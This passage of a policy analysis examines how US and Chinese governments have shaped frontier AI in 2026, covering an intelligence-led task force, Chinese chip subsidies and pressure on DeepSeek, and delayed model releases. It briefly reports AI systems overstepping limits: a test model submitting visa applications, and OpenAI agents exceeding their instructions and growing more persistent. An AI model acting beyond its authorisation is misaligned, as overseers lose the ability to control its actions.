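The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until 12 February 2027, unless it gets an extension. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins and other incidents. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to give these warnings. Reporting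 incidents would take companies some time, but much less than waiting for permission to release a model.

Leadership by intelligence agencies is likely to reduce openness more than it slows AI development. CAISI publishes some of its evaluations, so outsiders can argue with its methods, but only a small group can check a classified test or learn why a model failed it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the best hacking models for its own work and helps decide who else may have them. Other governments may find it harder to believe that American AI policy is mainly about safety when the country's top intelligence official runs it.

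### What China's government adds and takes away

China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. The world now spends that much on AI every three days, so the fund can keep start-ups in business but cannot close the gap in compute. Government customers have probably helped more than the fund in some fields, such as facial recognition.

Local governments also make computing cheaper. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. A data centre that used 50% more electricity at half the price would still save a quarter of its bill, but much of the subsidy covers the extra electricity used by the chips Beijing wants companies to use.

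DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence that this pressure has slowed a developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing anonymous sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and missed a planned May release. Like Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia chips, the pressure to use domestic chips slows developers today, though it may have benefits later.

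China controls researchers as well as chips. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The advice may stop some leaks, but it also cuts researchers off from colleagues and could discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home, though there is no good measure of either effect.

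China's checks on models are also stricter on paper. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. The assessments focus largely on political content. They have not visibly widened China's gap with the United States, which has averaged seven months throughout.

### Who held back the models of 2026?

It is difficult to measure how much the US government has slowed AI down because companies have held back models too.

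| Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Only selected partners got it | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Offline for at least two weeks | Anthropic, to comply with a government order |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Offline for two weeks, then limited to a small group | Anthropic, to comply with a government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 customers at first | OpenAI, at the government's request |
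| Astra, August | Release delayed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release delayed | OpenAI |

*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and the company worried about what it might do without authorisation. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions. The pause affected research directly, whereas the government's known interventions mostly affected releases. The exception is the NSA's request about encryption, which covers one narrow field.

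The public record shows little sign that government has sped up frontier AI research, and no sign that it has caused a large delay. Private money paid for nearly all the growth in compute, and probably would have under any recent administration. We can't know whether OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone at once without the June order. OpenAI might have been just as cautious without officials watching, or the delay it announced in September might have been partly due to the White House meeting the next day.

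Bego argues that if investors lost confidence, governments could come under pressure to keep the AI market afloat for strategic reasons. Trump has already suggested that the government might own a stake in the leading companies, which would give officials more influence over what the companies build.

Government involvement has most clearly sped up the state's own use of AI, where agencies can compare their purchasing times before and after the changes. The comparison is imperfect because models became much more useful over the same period, so agencies would have bought more of them without any memorandum. Shorter purchasing times also do not show that analysts make better judgements.

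Whether government involvement protects the US lead is the hardest to assess. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned after the release of Kimi K3 that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead. But a month's delay does less damage than a theft that gives a rival the whole model, so the delay is justified if it helps prevent one. The June order mainly gives defenders time to repair their systems. It does little to stop anyone from copying the model, and giving more people early access creates more places to steal it from.

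Companies could settle part of the argument by publishing the dates when they finished training each model, gave it to the government and released it. Outsiders could then see how much time passed between each step.
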